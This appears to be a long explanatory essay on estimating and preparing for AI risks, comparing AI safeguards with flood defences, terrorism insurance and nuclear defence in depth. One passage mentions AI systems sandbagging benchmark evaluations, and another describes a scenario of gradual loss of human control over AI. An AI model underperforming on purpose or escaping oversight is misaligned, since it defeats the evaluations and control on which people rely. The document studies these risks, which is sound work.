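Even a long record would not be enough to estimate some of these risks, because criminals and terrorists respond to what defenders do. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials needed a way to decide which bridges, ports and power stations to protect. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a method from 2006 that treats risk as the product of threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). This closely resembles the formula for floods.

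Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among its three terms. Suppose a depot has guards on half of all nights, and burglars always fail when the guards are there and always succeed when they are away. The burglars watch the depot, so they try to break in on one in ten unguarded nights and never on guarded ones. An analyst would find attempts on 5 percent of nights in police reports, and someone testing the locks on random nights would get in half the time. Multiplying this threat by this vulnerability gives a burglary on 2.5 percent of nights, but the true figure is 5 percent because every attempt succeeds. Multiplying would give the right answer for a hazard such as lightning, whose timing doesn't depend on whether guards are there.

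The forecast can also change what an attacker does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and picks the one in the middle. Another attacker, who has no idea what would work, copies whatever the experts rate as most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would be just as accurate as an expert one.

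Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker must choose between two ports, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The chance of success is 30 percent at port A and 60 percent at port B. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at either port by splitting the defences. Although B is the better target, splitting the defences saves more lives if the attacker can scout B first. The attacker has a 40 percent chance of finding that the attack on B would fail, and then turns to A. Defending B alone would save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences would save 576,000, because the attacker acts on better information than the defender has, even though the defender's probabilities are correct.

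Cox instead proposes working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence for which that response does the least damage. To do this, the defender must know a good deal about what the attacker wants and can find out. When the defender lacks this knowledge, Brown and Cox recommend preparing for the worst case within a range of plausible probabilities.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was less critical of the three terms, and called risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because analysts can consider each part without assuming that the three are independent and can simply be multiplied.

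*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detects fraudulent emails. If it stops the first hundred, the attacker learns from the failures and writes the next one differently. An analyst who assumes that every email has the same, independent chance of getting through will underestimate the chance that one eventually does. A formula based on that assumption still suits AI harms that involve no opponent. If a medical chatbot sometimes gets a dose wrong, a hospital can count the errors much as an engineer counts faulty valves.

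### Modelling attacks step by step

When there are too few past events to count, analysts can break a possible disaster into steps and estimate each one. Engineers have long done this for nuclear power stations. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, want AI developers to do it too. They point out that most AI testing measures only what a model can do, while a risk estimate also depends on who would misuse the model, against whom, and how much damage would follow.

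Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe SaferAI's method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each type of attack, they estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first make these estimates for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then look at problems from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and estimate how each number would change if the attackers had an AI system able to solve them. A computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges to calculate a distribution of possible annual losses.

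*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. With AI as it was in October 2025, the estimated risk rose for seven of them. It fell for espionage by the most capable attackers and for ransomware attacks (locking up a victim's data and demanding payment) on large companies. The fall may be partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and language models playing the part of experts estimated the rest. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very large losses. They also estimated the smaller-business scenario, where the increase in risk based on the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on theirs.

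Cybercrime is a favourable case for this method, since it already happens constantly and costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even so, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They didn't model how defenders might respond, and their approach can't handle a wholly new kind of attack. They also left out the kind of correlation Cox warned about, between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people.

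The method also relies on the benchmark scores being accurate. An AI system might score below its ability, either because the testers didn't bring out its full ability or because it was *sandbagging* (underperforming on purpose). That would lower every estimate at once, and Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other uncertainty in the models.

Numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't change, its makers have to explain why, whereas a warning of "significantly" more damage is very hard to disprove. Experts can also see which step of the estimate they disagree about. Checking the predictions will still be difficult, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly and it is hard to tell which change caused which.

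Other researchers trace how AI could cause a catastrophe without estimating the probability. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, including biological weapons and a sudden loss of control over AI. A map like this can show where somebody might interrupt the sequence, but not which of the six risks should get the most money.

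### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Scenario work can't cover disasters that nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central difficulty with AI, because a disaster has to be described before anyone can estimate its probability. They propose that one team keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The process would gradually identify more possible disasters, though nobody could ever say how many remained unimagined.

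The US government already estimates part of the risk from terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a yearly exercise in which the Treasury Department invents an attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack shuts down a large cloud computing provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers must take part. Modelled losses exceeded $240 billion in one case, an attack on nuclear power plants. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI.

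The Treasury asks what an attack would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is. In the terms used for floods, the answers cover exposure and vulnerability but not the frequency of the hazard. This makes the proposal more practical than it might seem, because a week without cloud computing costs a hospital about the same whether a terrorist, an AI agent or a careless engineer causes it. Insurers can therefore use what they know about other disasters. But they know much less about a disaster that spreads around the world and sets off others, and they have no accounting category for the loss of human control over AI.

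Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to implausible catastrophes. But underwriters can do that only if they are asked for probabilities. *Dark Speculation* proposes asking for them, while the Treasury's exercise asks only for losses, which could produce a series of enormous figures with no indication of how seriously to take them.

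The essay's most encouraging precedent is the market for terrorism insurance, which looked hopeless in autumn 2001 and is now thriving. But its success doesn't show that insurers have learned to predict terrorism, because the government has promised to pay most of the losses above a certain threshold.

For now, insurers are cautious about AI. EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies can't get as much cover as they would like. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes part of the problem to missing data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system. This would help most with the frequent, moderate harms that insurers are good at pricing. For extreme harms, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds.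 Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens, and a developer with poor safety practices would pay a higher rate. That could reward caution, but the rate would reflect the beliefs of investors and safety assessors, who have the same four years of evidence as everyone else.

### Asking 272 experts

One recent attempt to collect such beliefs is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see each other's reasons and may then revise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 24 risks over the next five years, on the assumption that nobody would take further measures against them. For 18 of the 24, they gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion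 in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 percent | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6 percent | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 percent | 15.1 to 27.5 |
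| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0 percent | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 percent | 8.9 to 18.1 |

Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as summaries of expert belief, whereas a flood's return period comes from measurements. The percentages can be converted into return periods, but they would still be summaries of belief. At a constant rate, 21.5 percent over five years is 4.7 percent a year, which would make a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities a "21-year flood". The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different panel, but not how far the whole panel might be from the truth. Events have hardly tested the estimate either, since an annual risk of 4.7 percent would produce four years without such a catastrophe more than 80 percent of the time.

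The estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so the financial threshold is far easier to reach than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much worse events, such as the death of 800 million people, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and the study didn't ask about their joint probability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely.

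The experts also considered a world in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent, and their estimate for each of the 24 risks was still at least 5 percent. The survey's description of those efforts was deliberately vague, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

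The ratings of vulnerability may be more useful than the percentages. The experts rated the users of AI and the people affected by its decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, and the companies that supply computing power as among the least vulnerable. Among industries, they were most worried about information, finance and national security. These ratings are also opinions, but people can check them before a catastrophe. For example, a bank can switch off an AI system for an afternoon to see what stops working, and it can arrange a backup without knowing how likely it is to need one.

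## Can society prepare for advanced AI as it prepares for disasters?

Nobody can stop an earthquake, so cities enforce building codes and rehearse rescues. Much disaster planning works this way, and some researchers want whole societies to prepare for advanced AI similarly. A bank, for example, can arrange a backup for its AI system, which protects the bank if the AI fails but doesn't make the AI safer. These researchers borrowed their main distinction from climate policy.

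Climate policy distinguishes *mitigation*, cutting emissions to limit warming, from *adaptation*, adjusting society so that the remaining warming does less harm. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for AI. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its capabilities, and limiting who may use it changes how widely those capabilities spread. Adaptation takes both as given and changes the rest of society to reduce the harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, and they think that for the most advanced AI, most of the effort still goes into changing the AI.

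They want more adaptation because capabilities are getting harder to control. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. As training gets cheaper, a rule for everyone who develops models above a fixed level of capability would apply to smaller and smaller firms, and someday perhaps to private citizens. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Later evidence supports this part of the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

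### From a new model to a stolen weapon design

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent email written for a particular person.

| Step | In the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes persuasive messages | Train it to refuse suspicious requests |
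| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Release it in stages, and cut off customers who break the rules |
| Use | A criminal has it write emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | *Avoidance*: hide staff contact details, and punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into confidential files | *Defence*: train staff, flag suspect emails, and let very few people open sensitive files |
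| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | *Remedy*: keep false documents on the server, and give engineers reasons not to work for that state |

The measures in the last three rows are adaptation. None of them requires the manufacturer to know which model wrote the email, and most would also work against a human con artist, so the money is not wasted if AI turns out to add little to the threat. Staff training loses value as the emails improve, but limiting who can open the files still helps after somebody has been fooled.

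The climate comparison suggests that a society should adapt as well as tackle the cause. Adaptation to climate change is necessary partly because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so some warming will continue whatever anyone does now. AI is similar in that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But adaptation also depends on warming being slow enough for a city to finish its sea wall, and AI may advance too quickly for similar preparations.

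### What the Dutch put behind their dikes

More than half of the Netherlands could flood. After a storm in 1953 killed over 1,800 people there, the country built dams and raised its dikes. In 2009 the government's national water plan added two more layers of protection. Spatial planning keeps the most vulnerable buildings off the lowest ground or raises them, and emergency response covers warnings, evacuation routes and rescue.

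Planners elsewhere combine measures in a similar way. *Trade-offs and synergies in managing coastal flood risk* (2020) models combinations of flood defences, using New York City as its case study. In one example, the city treats different ground differently. It abandons the lowest 20 centimetres, builds a five-metre levee further up, and alters the buildings in between to halve the flood damage they suffer.

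A dike keeps a hazard away from people, as a chatbot's refusals are meant to do. Spatial planning resembles a hospital's decision to keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system. Bernardi and colleagues classify such backup systems as remedy, although somebody has to pay for them years before anything goes wrong. The label could mislead a government into thinking that remedy can wait until after the disaster.

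The Dutch still spend most of their flood protection money on dikes. In a crowded country, a major flood would be ruinous even if everybody got out in time, so the other layers of protection supplement the dikes. Bernardi and colleagues likewise call adaptation a complement to controls on AI. Dutch flood policy is therefore not a reason to relax those controls.

The Dutch also have a numerical target for flood safety. Under standards in force since 2017, nobody living behind the main defences should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood, and the dikes have to meet those standards by 2050. Engineers can use this limit to calculate how high a particular dike must be, but no country has such a target for AI.

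### How prepared is anyone?

*Societal resilience* is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) try to measure it for AI using indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including medical stockpiles and the supply of cybersecurity professionals, which they suggest estimating from the number of GitHub users in a country. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

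Applying the framework to Australia revealed several gaps. The country could improve its stockpiles for health emergencies, screen purchases of dangerous biological and chemical materials, and get government departments to follow good cybersecurity practice. But the assessment could not establish whether Australia was resilient enough, because it had no defined standard and no comparable scores for other countries. It did not include an overall score.

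There is little evidence on how well any of the recommended measures works against harm from AI, a harder problem that even a full set of scores would not solve. Most of the measures come from public health, cybersecurity and disaster relief. Hospitals, for example, have long experience of power cuts but hardly any of losing an AI system that half their departments rely on.

Funding is uneven too. The UK AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £200,000 per project, totalling £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and expects eventually to spend a combined $25 billion on resilience and medical research. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba makes the foundation's case by analogy with fire and electricity. When Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in Manhattan in 1882, electricity brought fires,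 electrocutions and public panic. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national code then made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch.

This is a good description of how electricity became safe, but it doesn't show that AI will become safe the same way. Electricity behaves the same way in every house, and its accidents were frequent and mostly local, so engineers could learn from one fire how to prevent the next. Zaremba himself names speed as the critical difference. He writes that fire safety took millennia and electrical safety took decades, while AI resilience has to develop in years.

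People who favour "resilience" may want quite different policies. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) lists resilience among its five principles and asks Congress for a government-wide resilience plan. It also wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models, and federal law to override state laws on the same risks. A separate heading on resilience covers AI lessons in schools, job training, labels for AI-made images and the electricity supply for data centres. Zaremba's version of resilience includes research on keeping models under human control, which Bernardi and colleagues would mostly count as changing the AI.

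### Resilience as the main defence

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most ambitious case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the world. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first station, until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace because safety rules, habits and the slow reorganisation of work will hold it back. They also think people can stay in control of AI without any technical breakthrough.

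For catastrophic risks, they make resilience the overall approach. Since they consider every probability of an AI catastrophe to be guesswork, they look for policies that would help whichever camp turns out to be right, and they sort the candidates into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and skill, for instance by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to disclose more
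- direct precautions, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known threats
- spreading AI and its oversight widely, through open models, competition and several regulators in place of one

They hope that people who fear superintelligence can accept the first three. They concede that the last could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend it cautiously, with readiness to change course. Much of the practical dispute is about the last, since few people who worry about extinction object to whistleblower protection.

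They argue mainly against *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They say that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more draconian. Nonproliferation would also leave many applications running on the same few models, so a flaw in one model would expose every application built on it, much as worms in the 2000s exploited flaws shared by many Microsoft Windows computers.

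Their follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their economic argument but thinks the cyber and biological risks justify unusual government powers. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the history of cybersecurity. The internet let teenagers bring down major shopping sites, and the remedy was better software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could own a computer. Automated tools have outperformed humans at finding weaknesses in software for years, and anyone can use them for free. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

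Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against biological weapons at the steps after an attacker has the necessary information. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. In the 2025 essay they say that defences against ordinary bioterrorism will also be effective against AI-assisted bioterrorism. That seems too confident. The same checks would help, but AI could increase the number of attackers and help them evade the checks by suggesting materials that nobody screens for.

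In the follow-up they also admit that their argument about slow diffusion doesn't cover attackers, who can do harm without reorganising anything. A criminal can start using a new model tonight, while a hospital has to find the money, choose a supplier, train its staff and get legal approval. If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, defenders will be slow too, which complicates the case for resilience. They propose funding defences for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, but say the US government is not good at this kind of work.

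### Is there enough time?

The most common objection is that preparation takes years, while AI improves in months. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. Britain eventually did something like this for smoking and road deaths, but measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than anyone can deal with them, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

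*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that resilience improves with practice but that AI may offer few chances to practise. High water tests the Dutch dikes every winter, but defences against an engineered pandemic get no such regular test. Defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks do, which is one reason the document urges governments to learn what they can from current cyber threats.

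The objection is more serious the faster AI improves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will overturn every argument about what AI can't do. If that happens, a ten-year programme to strengthen hospitals will finish too late. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such scenarios, but a reader can doubt their forecast and still accept much of their advice. *AI is not normal technology* calls their view of AI as a mere tool deeply wrong, yet suggests that their policies may be right because AI is dangerous and defences must keep up with it.

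Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that if restricting a model delays its spread by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for that spread. This is a fair point, but it also supports the delay, because defenders can use those months to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning for voluntary testing before release, which gives defenders a head start, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for the same reason. For example, if a new model could find flaws in hospital software, its developer could let the software's makers use it first, then release it to everyone else once they had fixed the flaws it found.

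### What if nobody is left to recover?

Disaster recovery relies on help from outside. When a town floods, the next town sends boats, and the national government is still there to pay for the repairs. David Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

That is true of extinction, but resilience also includes measures that work before harm becomes that severe. A country that detects an engineered virus within days may keep it from becoming a global catastrophe. Krueger's objection is strongest against remedy and weakest against avoidance. Most of the harms in Bernardi and colleagues' examples are terrible but survivable, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

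Bernardi and colleagues' third example, loss of control, shows the difficulty better than extinction does. In it, companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient, until humans can no longer oversee them. One proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from power, much as competition authorities break up companies. This works only if the agencies still have more power than the systems they want to remove, and the example supposes that people have been losing that power. As a defence, Bernardi and colleagues also suggest spending heavily to make AI systems act as people wish. That looks like changing the AI, which adaptation was supposed to leave alone, so adapting to loss of control seems to require that efforts to change the AI have already worked.

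### Who does the adapting?

Another objection concerns fairness. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, note that talk of resilience can make technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility to people downstream, who then face pressure to "adjust". They add that technology companies use the word both to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. In the spear-phishing example, the arms manufacturer pays for the staff training, while the model's developer pays nothing.

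Sometimes this division of labour is sensible. Only a hospital can decide which of its wards could manage without AI, just as only a homeowner can move the fuse box upstairs. But those who do the work don't have to be the ones who pay for it. A government could tax AI developers to fund the hospital's backup, or make them liable for harm their models cause.

Simons and colleagues answer the objection by adapting Gandhi and colleagues' framework to measure what companies that deploy AI agents contribute to society's resilience. These companies increase vulnerability by spreading agents widely and letting customers become dependent on them. They can also reduce the harm, for example with tools that alert a customer as soon as an agent misbehaves, or with rules against using agents in critical services. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, so the trial covers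 only what Microsoft chose to publish.

OpenAI now does some of the adjusting itself. *Pacing our model development* announces that the company is slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs.

### The levee effect

Narayanan and Kapoor end their follow-up by warning that if a country relies on keeping AI in few hands and neglects resilience, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". Flood researchers have studied a version of this problem for 80 years.

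A levee makes the land behind it feel safe, so people build there, and the losses a flood could cause grow over time. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) credits this idea to a 1945 work by the American geographer Gilbert White, whose successors call it the *levee effect*. *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* (2022) adds that the new buildings may make the losses larger if the levee fails.

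In the earlier example of a thousand houses on a flood plain, a flood with a 1 percent annual chance meant an expected loss of $600,000 a year. A levee that cuts the chance to 0.2 percent reduces the expected loss to $120,000. If the safer land then attracts another four thousand houses, the expected loss climbs back to $600,000, and a flood that gets past the levee costs $300 million instead of $60 million. The levee may still have been worth building, since four thousand more families have somewhere to live. But anyone who counted only the lower chance of a flood would have badly overestimated how much the levee reduced the risk.

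New Orleans is the best-known case. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, Congress approved new levees, and developers built suburbs on drained marsh in the east. Hurricane Katrina broke through the levees in 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans, including those suburbs. How large the effect usually is is harder to measure. Governments tend to build levees where they expect a town to grow, so some of the houses would have been built anyway, and researchers have to find similar land without a levee for comparison. The effect also isn't inevitable, because a council can refuse permission to build.

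### Could AI safeguards work like levees?

If AI has a levee effect, visible safeguards make people trust AI more, so they rely on it for more important work and let their alternatives lapse. A failure of the safeguards would then do more damage than it would have before. There is some evidence that visible safeguards increase trust, but very little that failures do more damage as a result.

The Singapore document reports that safety worries have become a main obstacle to adopting AI agents, and says that trustworthy systems give people the confidence to adopt them. This is a reason to invest in safety, as the document points out, but it also implies that better safeguards will lead to wider use. Similarly, when children took swimming lessons, their parents became more confident and saw less need to supervise them.

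Simons and colleagues argue that society becomes more susceptible to a technology's failure when companies build it into critical infrastructure. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement, but it is hard to see how it could be false of a hospital that has dismissed the people who used to do the technology's work.

The rest is conjecture, because nobody seems to have tested whether organisations that buy AI with visible safeguards give up their backups sooner than others, or whether the harm from this extra reliance ever outweighs the protection. A researcher could start by comparing hospitals that use the same AI system, some with a safety certificate on display and some without, and asking each a year later how long it could keep working with the system switched off.

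The effect could be worse for AI than for floods. An engineer can measure a levee and estimate how large a flood would overtop it, but nobody can yet make a similar estimate for an AI safeguard. The safeguards that users notice may also have little to do with the danger those users face. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a bomb, its owner may conclude that it will be equally careful with patient records.

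On the other hand, heavier reliance does no harm if the protection is good enough. Millions of Dutch people live behind dikes, and the country has had nothing like the 1953 flood since. Whether AI safeguards can become that dependable depends on the safeguards themselves and can't be inferred from the levee effect.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm at a *given* level of diffusion, but they also recommend it because a better-prepared society could accept more open release of powerful models. Preparation would then lead to wider diffusion, and the new risks would offset some of the safety gained. That may be worthwhile, as building houses behind a levee may be, but a government should weigh the benefits of wider release against the added risks before agreeing to it.

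Flood planners limit the levee effect by controlling what people build on the protected land. A comparable rule for AI would limit dependence on it. For example, a regulator could let a hospital use as much AI as it liked, provided the hospital showed in a yearly test that it could still treat emergency patients with the system switched off.

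## When do several imperfect safeguards add up to strong protection?

The Dutch back up their dikes with spatial planning and evacuation routes because any dike can fail. AI developers often plan for safety in the same way, using several safeguards because each has gaps and hoping that nothing gets through all of them. How well this works depends less on the number of safeguards than on whether they fail for the same reasons.

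### From trenches to reactors

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, agency historian Thomas Wellock traces the idea to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough. An attacker who captured the first trench had lost men and time, and still faced the next one.

During the Second World War, reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. The people responsible for safety there borrowed military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, called the "last ditch" device, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators.

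In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the worst accidents that could happen at a large nuclear power station. NRC (2016) quotes its conclusion that even the destruction of the reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". By 1996 the international standard had five levels, which IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) lists roughly as follows:

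1. Careful design and construction prevent faults.
2. Control systems catch faults that occur anyway.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, deal with the accidents that the designers foresaw.
4. Staff limit the damage from an accident that goes beyond the design.
5. Emergency services protect people outside the plant from a release of radioactive material.

Preventing accidents comes first because a damaged plant behaves less predictably than an undamaged one. The IAEA also calls the independence of the levels a key element, for a mathematical reason.

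### How the numbers work

Suppose a harmful request to a chatbot has to get past three safeguards, and each misses 10 percent of such requests. If the misses are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the chance that the next one fails, then all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. Three mediocre safeguards then do as well as one that works 99.9 percent of the time, and they may be much easier to build.

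Suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as a power cut that disables all three. The shared cause strikes 2 percent of the time. The rest of the time, each safeguard still fails about 8 percent of the time for separate reasons, so all three fail together only about 0.05 percent of the time (0.08³ ≈ 0.0005). The joint failure rate is therefore about 2.05 percent, which is 20 times higher than before, even though each safeguard alone is as reliable as it was. Engineers use the term *correlated failure* when safeguards fail together because they share a weakness or a cause.

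A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the rate from about 2.05 to 2.00 percent, and a hundred more would not get it below 2 percent. Making each safeguard's own failures ten times rarer would also barely help, but making the shared cause half as common would roughly halve the rate.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare safeguards that fail independently with safeguards that always fail together. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would, if independent, all fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always failed together, they would all fail 10 percent of the time, so a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time would be better than all ten.

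Even a joint failure rate of 0.1 percent may be too high if there are many attempts. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. At a joint failure rate of 2 percent, about 50 attempts give the same chance. A nuclear power station may go decades without a severe earthquake, but some of a popular chatbot's hundreds of millions of users try to misuse it every day.

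### Slices of cheese

The best-known model of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model of the English psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. *From theory to practice* traces the model to Reason's work with a nuclear engineer, John Wreathall. The model took about ten years to develop, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020).

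Reason distinguished the mistakes of front-line staff from *latent* failures, such as bad management decisions, which may go unnoticed for years. A latent failure can weaken several safeguards at once. If a hospital cuts its staff, for example, the nurses are tired, the pharmacists are rushed, and nobody has time to check the work of either. An AI company's launch deadline could similarly shorten the safety testing, the work on the filters and the training of the people who watch for misuse. An engineer might think these safeguards are independent, although they all depended on the same schedule.

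People who use the Swiss cheese model often disagree about what it means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly in health care quality, who said they knew the model well. On average, their answers matched Perneger's on about 15 of 23 questions, when guessing would have matched 11 or 12. Almost 90 percent agreed that plugging a hole makes health care safer, but only 32 percent agreed that adding a slice does. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger decided which answers were right, so the exact scores don't matter much. Still, writers on AI often use the model to recommend adding slices, and most of these respondents didn't read it that way.

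Perneger also describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and contrasts this with deliberate action. Reason wanted to explain accidents, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug, in which nobody is looking for the holes.

### One earthquake, two failures

Safeguards can fail together even when nobody intends harm. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan needed electricity to cool its reactors after a shutdown. It could take power from the grid or its own diesel generators, and it had batteries for essential instruments and controls.

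The National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) reconstructs what happened on 11 March 2011. When a huge earthquake struck at 14:46, the three running reactors shut down automatically. The shaking brought down a transmission tower and wrecked substation equipment, which cut the plant off from the grid. The diesel generators started within about a minute, as designed.

The first tsunami wave arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake, and a second followed about ten minutes later. The water flooded pumps, generators, batteries and the panels that distribute electricity. Five of the plant's six units lost their main power within minutes. The worst-hit control rooms went dark, and staff collected batteries from vehicles to run the instruments. The fuel in three reactors melted.

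Multiplying the chance of losing the grid by the chance of losing the generators would have badly underestimated the risk of losing both, because one earthquake caused both failures. The shaking knocked out the grid, and the wave the earthquake raised knocked out the generators.

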